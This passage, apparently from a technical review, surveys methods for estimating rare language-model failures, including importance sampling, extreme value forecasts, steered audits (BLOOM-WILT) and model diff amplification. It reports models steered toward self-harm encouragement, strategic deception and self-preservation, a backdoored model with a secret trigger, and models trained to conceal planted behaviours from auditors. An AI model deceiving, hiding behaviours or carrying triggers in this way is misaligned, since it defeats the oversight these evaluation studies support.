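| Angell and colleagues' estimator | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 0.6 |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.4 |
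| Weighted Ensemble, best grouping | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.2 |

In every row, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a single run could easily be off by several times. The best version of Weighted Ensemble was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Another version that used internal activations only matched plain sampling, and random grouping was more than five times worse. An evaluator would not know in advance which grouping to choose.

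Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their mean estimates came to the reference, but the data cannot support that ranking. The reference is based on about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a standard error of 28%. Even for the best method, the mean of 40 runs is uncertain by 25%.

The steered samplers were far better at finding toxic stories than at measuring their frequency. An unsteered run of this size would usually find none, but 77% of the final outputs were toxic with the best version of Weighted Ensemble, and about 45% were toxic with the two proposal-based methods. Any of the three would help evaluators who want examples to study, even where its frequency estimate is no better than counting toxic outputs in an unsteered run.

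On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues gave each method 1,024 samples per run and averaged five runs, with 10,000 plain samples as the reference:

| Category of harmful request | Plain-sampling reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues' estimator | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 0.8% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
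| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Weighted Ensemble came closest for all three behaviours, but the first two are common enough to measure with plain sampling. With 1,024 outputs, plain sampling would have standard deviations of about 0.5 and 0.6 percentage points for these two, while Liu and colleagues report 0.5 and 0.8 for Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble showed a clear gain only for illegal goods, where its spread was less than half that of plain sampling, and five runs are too few to establish the size of that gain.

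Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues steered sampling toward severely toxic stories, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the lowest threshold, the reference probability was 2.9 in 10,000. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave 1.1 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues' estimator gave 1.2, both about 60% too low. The versions of Weighted Ensemble that used internal activations were within about 2% of the reference.

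A proposal aimed at severe toxicity produces few mildly toxic stories. Reusing its samples for a broader definition of toxicity still gives an unbiased estimate in principle, as long as the proposal gives every output some probability, but the estimate would need many more samples to become accurate. Weighted Ensemble keeps harmless and mildly toxic stories in its sample with their proper weights, which could help a developer whose safety policy changes every few months. However, the test only relaxed a threshold on the same score, and the method might do worse on a new category of harm unrelated to the original grouping.

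### Revising one output many times

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses transition path sampling, another technique from physics. The sampler starts with a complete output, cuts it at some point and lets the model write a new ending. It accepts or rejects the revision under a rule that depends on the output's score, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. In the long run, the accepted outputs follow the exponential form of the target distribution for graded scores, with a constant that sets the strength and direction of the bias.

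Dorman and colleagues ran these chains at ten strengths in each direction, then combined the results with 200,000 ordinary outputs by solving for all the normalising constants together. This gives the whole distribution of the score, so an evaluator can afterwards find the probability that the score passes any threshold.

They applied it to TinyStories-8M with two scores, the log-probability of the text and a readability index that rises with word and sentence length. A children's-story model should rarely write text at university reading level, so a high index served as a mild stand-in for misalignment. Using about 400 million tokens per score, the chains estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could with the same number of tokens, and the relative confidence intervals in the tails were much narrower.

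Successive outputs in a chain resemble each other, so a chain may need to run for a very long time to cover the full range of outputs it should sample. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their own size. They think those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, but they had no independent reference values for the far tail.

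Yang and colleagues tested the method on their single-token events, using somewhat more compute than their own estimator. The method was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. A chain that rewrites endings has difficulty reaching a rare kind of output if no intermediate output scores well.

Many of the chains' outputs with the highest reading level were long repetitions of a single syllable. The model gave these repetitions quite high probability once they had started, and the readability formula counts each one as a single very long word. They are genuine outputs of the model, but they have little to do with difficult prose, and Dorman and colleagues suggest a simple filter against repetition.

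### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit path extrapolation estimates the base model's compliance rate without importance weights. The evaluator blends the logits of the base model with those of a less safe version, in proportions ranging from entirely one to entirely the other, and measures how often each blend complies with a harmful request. Compliance is common near the less safe end, so measuring it there takes few rollouts. The evaluator then plots the logarithm of the compliance rate against the blending proportion, fits a straight line to the points where the rate is below 50%, and extends the line to the base model.

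The developers of this method tested it on Qwen 3 4B, an open model, and on a version modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They took the requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, that the base model never complied with in 100 rollouts. They divided these into those that drew at least one harmful answer in 100,000 rollouts and those that drew none. Extrapolation separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer rollouts.

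The 30-fold saving applies to sorting requests by risk. Success was measured by the chance that a randomly chosen request from the riskier group receives a higher estimate than one from the safer group. Multiplying every estimate by a thousand would leave that score unchanged, so the method could be excellent at picking out requests that deserve a more compute-intensive test and still give unreliable probabilities. The straight line is also an empirical pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold, and unlike a weighted estimate, the extrapolation does not approach the true probability as the number of rollouts grows.

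Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test. But the importance sampler drew directly from the less safe model, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues use to reduce the divergence. The result therefore gives little indication of how their full estimator would compare.

### Failures that the less safe model does not share

Estimates that start from a less safe model assume that it fails in roughly the same ways as the original, only more often. Suppose a safety-trained model has two ways of answering a harmful request. It complies at once with probability one in ten million, and it declines at first and then drifts into an answer with probability nine in ten million, for a total of one in a million. The less safe version complies at once 90% of the time, but drifts as rarely as the original.

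An evaluator who draws 1,000 outputs from the less safe version will get about 900 harmful ones, almost certainly all of the first kind. If these outputs have similar weights, the largest weight is a tiny share of the total and the effective sample size looks excellent. But the estimate is one in ten million, a tenth of the true probability. In about one run in 1,100, a drifting answer would appear with a weight of 1 and raise the estimate to 1,000 times the true probability.

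Extrapolation has the same problem. The blends that the evaluator can measure contain only immediate compliance, so a line fitted to them gives an estimate of one in ten million for the base model. When the rates of two kinds of failure each follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, their combined rate follows a curve that flattens toward the base model. A line fitted at the steered end will therefore underestimate the base model's rate.

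It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Angell and colleagues' estimates agree with brute force, which suggests that, for plain harmful requests, their altered models cover most of the ways in which small models fail at rates above one in a thousand. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, however, both proposal-based methods underestimated the failure rate in two of the three categories, though five runs are too few to tell whether the methods missed a kind of failure or were unlucky. The problem could be worse for rarer failures, because safety training may suppress the most obvious routes to failure most strongly. The failures that remain in a well-trained model would then be the ones that a crudely altered version seldom shows.

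Evaluators can limit the error by drawing half of their outputs entirely from the base model and calculating the weights for the combined set. No weight can then exceed 2, so the method needs at most about twice as many samples as plain sampling. This prevents the extreme overestimates, but 1,000 samples would still miss the drifting answers. Evaluators are more likely to find them if they use several less safe versions of the model, made in different ways. If the estimates from these versions differ widely, they may be unreliable.

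The most direct check is to take an output in which the base model misbehaved without steering and calculate its probability under the proposal. In the example, nine out of ten natural failures would be drifting answers with a weight of about 1, ten million times the estimate. One such output is enough to show that the proposal has missed an important kind of failure. Finding one before release would take about a million rollouts, but a developer whose model is already in use may have one in a user's report.

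## From one prompt to real use

An estimate for a single prompt leaves open how often users send that prompt or others like it. The failure rate in real use is an average over all the prompts that users send:

rate in use = Σ_c D(c) × Z(c)

Here D(c) is prompt c's share of traffic, and Z(c) is the probability that one reply to c shows the target behaviour. Steered sampling can measure a very small Z(c), but it does not find the prompts that contribute most to the sum.

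Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a 10% chance of a harmful reply, and every other prompt has a one-in-a-billion chance. The overall rate of harmful replies in real use is then about one in a million, and nearly all of them come from the risky prompts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 prompts at random from real traffic has a 99% chance of drawing none of the risky ones. The average across the sample would then be one in a billion, a thousand times too low, even if the estimate for each prompt were perfect.

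### Harmless rewordings

Two prompts that ask for the same thing can carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 StrongREJECT requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. (Grok-3 refused to reword the other four.) They then used their importance sampler to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each version.

For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated probability of the target behaviour was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the riskiest rewording, which is 300 million times as high. The first estimate may be too low, but even if the true probability were one in a million, the rewording would be 1,500 times as risky.

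Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance. As a check, Angell and colleagues took 100 requests and drew 100 ordinary outputs for the original and for the riskiest rewording. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful output:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

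So the effect is real, although some of it may come from changes in meaning. In one original request, the user says they want to trick a shop into giving a refund, while the reworded version drops the word "trick" and asks for help to proceed legally. A model could reasonably treat the two differently.

If users were equally likely to use each of the 26 versions of the Phi-4 request, the average probability of failure would be at least 1.5 × 10⁻³ ÷ 26, or about 6 in 100,000. That is more than ten million times the estimate for the original wording. An evaluator who tests only one wording per request may therefore learn very little about how often the model fails on that request in real use.

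### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers may also want to know how risky the worst prompt will be among the many they have not tested. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose probability of a harmful reply is at most τ. If n prompts arrive independently, the chance that all of them stay at or below τ is F(τ)ⁿ, so:

P(at least one of n prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance of seeing at least one such prompt is about 10% in 1,000 prompts and over 99.99% in 100,000.

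F(τ) is hard to estimate from a small test. If none of 1,000 tested prompts exceeds τ, the observed share at or below τ is 1, and the formula gives a zero chance that any prompt will exceed τ in use, however many arrive. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to predict floods higher than any on record, instead extrapolates from the largest values in the sample.

Jones and colleagues applied it to language models. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts scoring above ψ, falls along a straight line:

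log S(ψ) = a × ψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n exceeds, which serves as the forecast for the worst of n prompts:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The slope a is negative, so the forecast rises with n. Each time n grows tenfold, log p shrinks in magnitude by the same factor. For example, if the fitted line gives 10⁻⁸ for the worst of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a quarter with each tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or 4 in 10,000, for 100,000.

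Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The models under test included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger sets. Their baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The errors below are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

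| Quantity | Size of the larger set | Gumbel forecast | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 100,000 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 tested prompts | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

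For most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which can be calculated directly from the model's logits, but a real harmful answer could take many forms. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 or 500 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and counting those containing a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 powers of ten. But the average absolute error in the probability itself was also 0.17, which implies that the worst prompts produced the keyword in a large share of outputs, so the test is weak evidence about rare behaviours.

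Jones and colleagues also forecast how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, using 100,000 versions for different jobs and personalities. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.06 powers of ten overall, and by 0.19 when no tested system prompt had raised the probability of the misaligned answer above 50%. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from its behaviour in open-ended use.

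All these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer direction. A rare but very risky kind of prompt can offset this if the test set misses it. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is in an unusual format that makes the model fail half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 98% chance of missing that format, while a set of 90,000 has an 83% chance of including it. If the test misses the format, its ten highest scores will contain no sign of the danger.

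The extrapolation in these experiments spans at most about three and a half powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion would span six, and attackers who adapt to the model would also change the mix of prompts.

Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast on their 7,725 reworded requests. They estimated F(τ) from a random 30% of the requests and used the formula directly, without fitting a curve. The forecasts closely matched the results for the other 70% at several thresholds. However, the 70% was only about 2.3 times as large as the 30%, so the forecasts required little extrapolation. A random split also puts rewordings of nearly every request in both parts. The experiment therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of requests already tested, but not for new requests.

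Angell and colleagues suggest using their probability estimates in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, in place of the fixed sentences. A forecast based on the ten highest scores may pick out prompts whose estimates are too high by chance. Re-estimating those ten prompts' probabilities from fresh samples would reduce this problem.

### Treating the prompt as random

Another group of methods defines a distribution over prompts and estimates how often a random prompt triggers the behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024) set out an early version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They built prompts by drawing each token independently from a simple list, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. They then estimated the probability that the model, which always chose its highest-scoring next token, would output a particular rare token.

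The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could measure the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimator about 65,000 model calls. Importance samplers searched for prompts that raised the token's logit, then corrected for having favoured those prompts. Activation extrapolation fitted a distribution to the model's logits or internal activations and extended it to the rare event. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did better.

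Importance sampling gives a nonzero estimate only if it finds at least one prompt that produces the target token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that it often found none for the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. The paper's alternative applies multilevel splitting to the activations just before the model computes its logits. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the event occurs when the score is above zero.

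To keep the altered copies realistic, the sampler uses a distribution fitted to the activations that ordinary random prompts produce. If the fit is poor, the estimate can be biased no matter how many samples the evaluator draws. In tests on the same small models, splitting was less biased than the best activation-extrapolation method, though its errors varied more from token to token. The older method tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, so an evaluator who considers underestimates much worse than overestimates might still prefer it. Splitting also produces activations rather than prompts, so it gives the evaluator no examples to read.

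*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varies the parameters of benchmark questions instead. It learns which values cause more errors, samples them more often and reweights the results to estimate the model's error rate.

RareTrap, the method of Eshra and colleagues, only needs to send prompts and read replies. It draws 200 random numbers and uses a surrogate model's token representations to turn them into a string of 40 tokens. It sends this string to the model under test and measures the length or repetitiveness of the reply. It then applies multilevel splitting to the random numbers, keeping the tenth of prompts with the most extreme replies at each level.

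For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. The chance of reaching each of the first three, given that a reply had reached the one before, was one in ten, and the chance of then reaching the last was about a third. Multiplying these gave an estimated probability of 3.4 in 10,000 that a reply would run to at least 20,000 tokens. The estimate used 3,700 replies. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used the whole token budget, so the user would have received no text.

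These figures depend heavily on the surrogate. Qwen3.8-27B's estimated probability of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Each surrogate defines a different set of prompts, so neither estimate is wrong.

The methods therefore estimate different probabilities:

| Method | What varies at random | Probability it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The output for a fixed prompt | A reply to that prompt is harmful |
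| Jones and colleagues | The prompts, and the outputs when forecasting overall risk | The worst prompt's probability of harm, or the chance of at least one harmful output |
| Wu and Hilton | A prompt made of independent tokens | The model's top next token is a chosen rare token |
| Activation-space splitting | Activations that imitate those from random prompts | The same as for Wu and Hilton, if the imitation is accurate |
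| RareTrap | A prompt built with a surrogate model | The reply is extremely long or repetitive |

Numbers from different rows can differ widely and still both be correct. For example, a model might refuse harmful requests 60% of the time and answer them 40% of the time. If its refusals always begin with the most probable token, a method that uses greedy decoding will measure a failure rate of zero, while one that samples outputs will measure 40%. RareTrap used greedy decoding for open models but the providers' default sampling for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the estimates for those two also reflect randomness in the replies.

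### Hidden reasoning and conversations

Many current models write a chain of reasoning before they answer. Angell and colleagues propose including it in the importance weight. For a prompt c, reasoning r and answer a, the weight of a harmful output is:

w(r, a) = p₀(r, a | c) ÷ q(r, a | c)

The weight has to be computed over the reasoning as well as the answer, even if the judge reads only the answer. An enormous number of reasoning chains can lead to the same answer, and computing the answer's probability alone would mean adding up its probability across all of them. An outside tester who cannot see the reasoning, or the probabilities of its tokens, cannot compute the weight.

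The evaluator could steer only the answer and sample the reasoning from the base model, so that the reasoning adds nothing to the weight. This works poorly if the model decides what to do while reasoning. Most steered answers would then follow reasoning in which the model had decided to refuse, and their weights would be tiny. The reasoning behind most real failures would be sampled as rarely as before.

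For a conversation, Angell and colleagues use a simulated user, usually another language model, to write the user's messages. The weight is a product over the replies of the model under test:

w = Πₜ [p₀(xₜ | hₜ) ÷ q(xₜ | hₜ)]

Here xₜ is the model's reply at turn t, and hₜ is the conversation up to that point. The simulated user's probabilities cancel because the same simulator generates the user's messages with and without steering.

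The divergence from the target adds up over replies as it does over tokens, so the weights become less useful as the conversation grows. If each reply adds 1.5 nats, one reply needs about five samples, but ten replies need about three million, which is more than plain sampling would take to find a one-in-a-million behaviour. Steering only one or two replies keeps the weights usable, but the evaluator has to know which replies matter.

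If simulated users behave unrealistically, the estimated failure rate can be wrong no matter how many conversations are sampled. For example, a model might misbehave only after a user has repeated a refused request twice, and then in only one of every 1,000 such conversations. If 1% of real users persist that long, the true rate is one in 100,000 conversations. Simulated users who persist half the time would produce an estimate 50 times too high, and if they never persisted, the estimate would be zero. The evaluator cannot reweight the simulated messages to match real ones without knowing how probable each message is among real users. Starting from recorded conversations and sampling only the model's next reply avoids this problem, but misses failures that develop over later turns.

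### Copying an agent's surroundings

Weighted Ensemble avoids steep importance weights, but it has to copy particles. In Liu and colleagues' tests, that only meant duplicating text.

During a run, an agent may edit files, start programs or change a database, and later results depend on those changes as well as on the text. If two copies of a run share one set of files and one copy deletes a document, the other will find it missing, even though nothing in its own history explains the loss. The second copy is then no longer a possible continuation of the original run, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

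The evaluator therefore has to copy the environment along with the text, for example by saving and restoring a snapshot of a virtual machine. With 1,000 particles and 20 checkpoints, this could require restoring up to 20,000 snapshots. Repeating the agent's earlier commands in a fresh environment also works, but only if they produce the same results each time. The evaluator cannot copy a live website or another company's server, so they have to simulate it. An unrealistic simulation distorts the estimate in the same way as an unrealistic user.

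### The largest models and longest outputs tested

Researchers have checked most of these methods only on small models and short outputs:

| Source | Largest model | Longest output | Check on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion parameters | 50 tokens | Independently estimated probabilities |
| Angell and colleagues | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | Single replies without hidden reasoning | 10,000 ordinary outputs per request |
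| Jones and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Fixed sentences and multiple-choice answers | Larger sets of prompts |
| Eshra and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sizes undisclosed | 20,000 tokens, and up to 100,000 in a further test | Ordinary sampling in four cases |

The largest model in these checks of estimates of a fixed prompt's failure rate is Phi-4, and the longest task is a single reply. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) tested logit path extrapolation on the smaller Qwen 3 4B.

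RareTrap has been applied to larger models and much longer outputs, including those of reasoning models. But a reply that runs to 100,000 tokens because the model cannot stop is very different from a long task that an agent completes. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in their four comparisons with ordinary sampling. None of these studies measured how often an agent fails when using tools over many steps, although Yang and colleagues give agents as the reason for their work.

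A recent test on computer code suggests that even slightly longer tasks can cause problems. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied versions of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to write more secure code. ALE compares the token probabilities before and after fine-tuning and shifts them in the opposite direction to fine-tuning until failures become common. From one batch of outputs, it then estimates the fine-tuned model's failure rate without the shift in two ways. The first is standard importance weighting. The second uses the failures' token probabilities to calculate how quickly the failure rate changes with the strength of the shift, then extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model.

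With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, ALE could estimate failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rates. Importance weighting was more accurate than extrapolation when the model completed a single expression, where failures took only one form. When the model wrote a whole function body, failures took several forms that the push did not always reproduce, and importance weighting sometimes made large errors that extrapolation avoided.

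## Whether steering finds dispositions that ordinary audits miss

Evaluators audit a model to find out what it does wrong. They need to know this before they can estimate how often a particular misbehaviour occurs. Steering improves an audit if it finds tendencies that the unsteered model has and that ordinary testing would miss with the same computing time. The broadest test of this is BLOOM-WILT, which Skapars and Manino published in August 2026.

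### An automated auditor and a steered model

BLOOM is an open-source auditing program that needs only a short description of a behaviour. A language model, the auditor, works out what the behaviour involves, invents scenarios in which a chatbot might show it, plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and rates each transcript from 0 to 10. A conversation that fails to elicit the behaviour has no influence on the next one.

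WILT changes only the conversations, in two ways. The first, G-PAIR, changes the user's side of the conversation. The auditor tries each scenario several times and reviews its earlier transcripts and ratings before choosing a new approach.

The second is LogitTilt, which steers the replies by adding two sets of log-probabilities at each token. One set comes from the model on the ordinary conversation. The other comes from the same model with added instructions to show the behaviour, and is multiplied by a strength β. A floor blocks any token that the unsteered model gives a probability below one in 10,000.

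Skapars and Manino tested four open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on eight behaviours. Seven were harmful, and the eighth was a harmless control, mentioning goblins in unrelated conversations, a quirk ChatGPT once acquired in training. Each behaviour had 100 scenarios, and each conversation had three user messages and three replies. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a larger open model, served as auditor and judge.

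The baseline was unmodified BLOOM with eight attempts per scenario. WILT had five because its attempts take longer, so both used about the same computing time. For each scenario, the researchers selected one attempt, aiming for a high rating while trying to keep the average token probability no lower than the baseline's.

The table gives the average rating as a percentage of the maximum, for the baseline and then for WILT:

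| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racial bias | 84 → 97 | 78 → 87 | 60 → 79 | 65 → 70 |
| Political bias | 91 → 100 | 80 → 99 | 84 → 99 | 75 → 80 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 98 → 100 | 93 → 100 | 67 → 100 | 91 → 99 |
| Encouraging self-harm | 83 → 100 | 50 → 100 | 51 → 100 | 35 → 32 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 70 → 82 | 49 → 100 | 30 → 93 | 17 → 19 |
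| Strategic deception | 86 → 98 | 89 → 93 | 68 → 97 | 73 → 70 |
| Self-preservation | 53 → 94 | 62 → 87 | 55 → 100 | 47 → 48 |
| Goblins (control) | 11 → 86 | 13 → 85 | 12 → 96 | 11 → 12 |

These percentages are average ratings, so 51% could mean that half the conversations were flagrant and half harmless, or that all of them were borderline. Under the self-harm rubric, a caring, appropriate reply scores 1 or 2 out of 10, so a model that never misbehaved would still score at least 10%. Each rating also describes a selected attempt. For self-harm encouragement in Qwen3.5-4B, a single unsteered conversation per scenario averaged 23.5%, and choosing among eight raised that to 51%.

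WILT beat the baseline in 30 of the 32 combinations. Its gains averaged 42 points for Qwen, 29 for Phi, 23 for Llama and 2 for Gemma. Three of Gemma's six improvements were 2 points or less, small enough to be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from LogitTilt, which by itself reached 99.5% on Qwen's self-harm scenarios, against 66.2% for G-PAIR.

The same model selected and rated the transcripts, so some of the gain could have come from text that exploited its quirks as a judge. Skapars and Manino therefore had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate the Qwen self-harm transcripts. The baseline fell to 44% and WILT to 94%, so the gap remained. A cruder method, which favoured the same behaviour-related words at every step, fell from 65% to 45%, so almost all of its apparent advantage over the baseline had depended on the first judge.

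### What the ordinary audit had missed

The most informative check measures how much ordinary sampling it takes to match steering. For six combinations of model and behaviour, Skapars and Manino gave the steered and unsteered versions of a model the same user messages and compared single replies. They then drew more unsteered replies to each message until the best of them matched, on average, the rating of one steered reply. This took between 11 and 898 replies, with a median of 48.5. Self-harm encouragement in Qwen took the most.

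In all six cases, the unsteered model could produce replies that the judge rated as highly as the steered ones. An audit with eight attempts per scenario missed them because it drew too few replies, and a developer who drew a thousand would have found them without steering. Steering still saves a worthwhile amount of computation, since a steered token takes two runs of the model rather than hundreds.

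The scenarios where the behaviour is rarest determine the figure of 898, so it does not mean that the behaviour occurs once in 898 replies. Suppose a model misbehaves in one reply in five in half the scenarios, and in one in 300 in the other half. It misbehaves in about one reply in ten on average, but an evaluator would need about 900 replies per scenario to see the behaviour in 97% of scenarios.

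The replies that ordinary sampling eventually produced also differed from the ones LogitTilt had generated. LogitTilt gave them no higher probability than it gave to earlier, lower-rated unsteered replies. Steering had made some kinds of misbehaviour much more likely but did not change the likelihood of others.

The goblin control raises a harder problem, because steering produced high scores in models that had shown no sign of a tendency to talk about goblins. Without steering, all four models scored between 11% and 13%, about the bottom of the scale, but three of them scored between 85% and 96% with WILT. The models can talk about goblins when instructed, and LogitTilt carried the effect of the instructions into conversations that contained none. A high rating under steering may therefore reflect how well the model follows the hidden instructions, so an evaluator needs unsteered samples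 before calling the behaviour a disposition. The comparison of sample counts provided such samples for political bias, self-harm encouragement and strategic deception, but not for goblins.

This also changes the safety rankings. The baseline made Qwen look safer than Llama by more than 30 points on delusions, self-harm and medical advice. Under WILT, both models scored about 100% on delusions and self-harm, and Qwen scored higher than Llama on medical advice. Skapars and Manino conclude that the two models are equally unsafe. They assume that WILT's ranking reflects worst-case behaviour more accurately because WILT finds more examples.

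That is reasonable for a worst case. But the baseline may be the better guide for a buyer who wants to know which model will misbehave more often, because two models at the top of a scale can still fail at very different rates.

For a similar reason, Gemma's good results could mean that it is safer or just that it is harder to steer. It sometimes refused even when instructed to encourage self-harm, which limits how well LogitTilt can steer it. The researchers also chose β separately for each combination of model and behaviour, to keep the text about as probable as the baseline's. For self-harm, this gave a β of 0.5 for Gemma, compared with 1.5 for Qwen and 3.5 for Phi. Gemma's score of 12% on goblins suggests that difficulty of steering is at least part of the explanation.

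### Amplifying what training changed

LogitTilt can look only for a behaviour that someone has thought to describe. Model diff amplification drops that requirement by comparing a model before and after a stage of training. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced it in August 2025, in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. The sampler draws each token from exaggerated logits:

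amplified logits = after + α × (after − before)

The evaluator reads the resulting text for anything unexpected.

Earlier research had shown that a model trained entirely on bad examples in one area can start to misbehave in others. Aranguri and McGrath wanted a more realistic case for their main test, so they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice of which only a small fraction was bad. With 5% bad advice, about one in 10,000 of the model's answers to a question about a troubled marriage was harmful. Amplification at α = 0.3 raised this to one in 30. Across the mixtures they tried, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

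However, the judge seems to have labelled answers harmful too readily. One of the six randomly chosen answers that it labelled harmful only advised the user to build a friendship with her husband. A person reading the amplified answers would probably still notice that something had gone wrong in training, but the one in 30 is only a rough figure.

A second test used a model whose later behaviour was already known. OLMo 2 1B, an open model, refused a mildly harmful request in all of 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied about once in 100 attempts afterwards. When only 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version of this partly trained model complied once in 25. Amplification revealed a real change before ordinary sampling could, although it overstated the final rate fourfold. This is the clearest case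 of steering finding something that an ordinary test of the same model had missed, but it concerns one request to one small model.

The third test used a model with a backdoor: it had been trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 outputs normally and one in 50 with amplification. An auditor could use amplification to learn what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. The method depended on the model sometimes producing the phrase without the trigger, and Aranguri and McGrath point out that a perfect backdoor would prevent this.

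They present amplification as a way to detect unwanted behaviours rather than to measure how common they are. But it can still miss rare behaviours. Suppose fine-tuning raises a revealing token's probability from one in a billion to one in 10 million. Ignoring the final rescaling, α = 1 raises it to one in 100,000 and α = 2 to one in 1,000. But α = 2 also triples every other logit difference between the two models, so the text may become incoherent before the revealing token appears. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Diff Mining* and propose reading the logit differences directly, without generating text.

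Kocher and colleagues' method gives a model and its fine-tuned version the same 1,000 ordinary texts, records which tokens' logits fine-tuning raised most at each of the first 30 positions, and lists the tokens that appear most often. They tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to act on 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to conceal this. The list included words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for a belief that recipes should contain it. However, they made these matches knowing all 52 beliefs, and some of the words, such as "math", are too broad to lead an auditor to the right one. They recommend the list as a first step in an audit, which seems about right.

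### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test an auditing method properly only if they know what it should find, so they plant behaviours in models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest public set, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. Further training taught them not to disclose the behaviour when asked.

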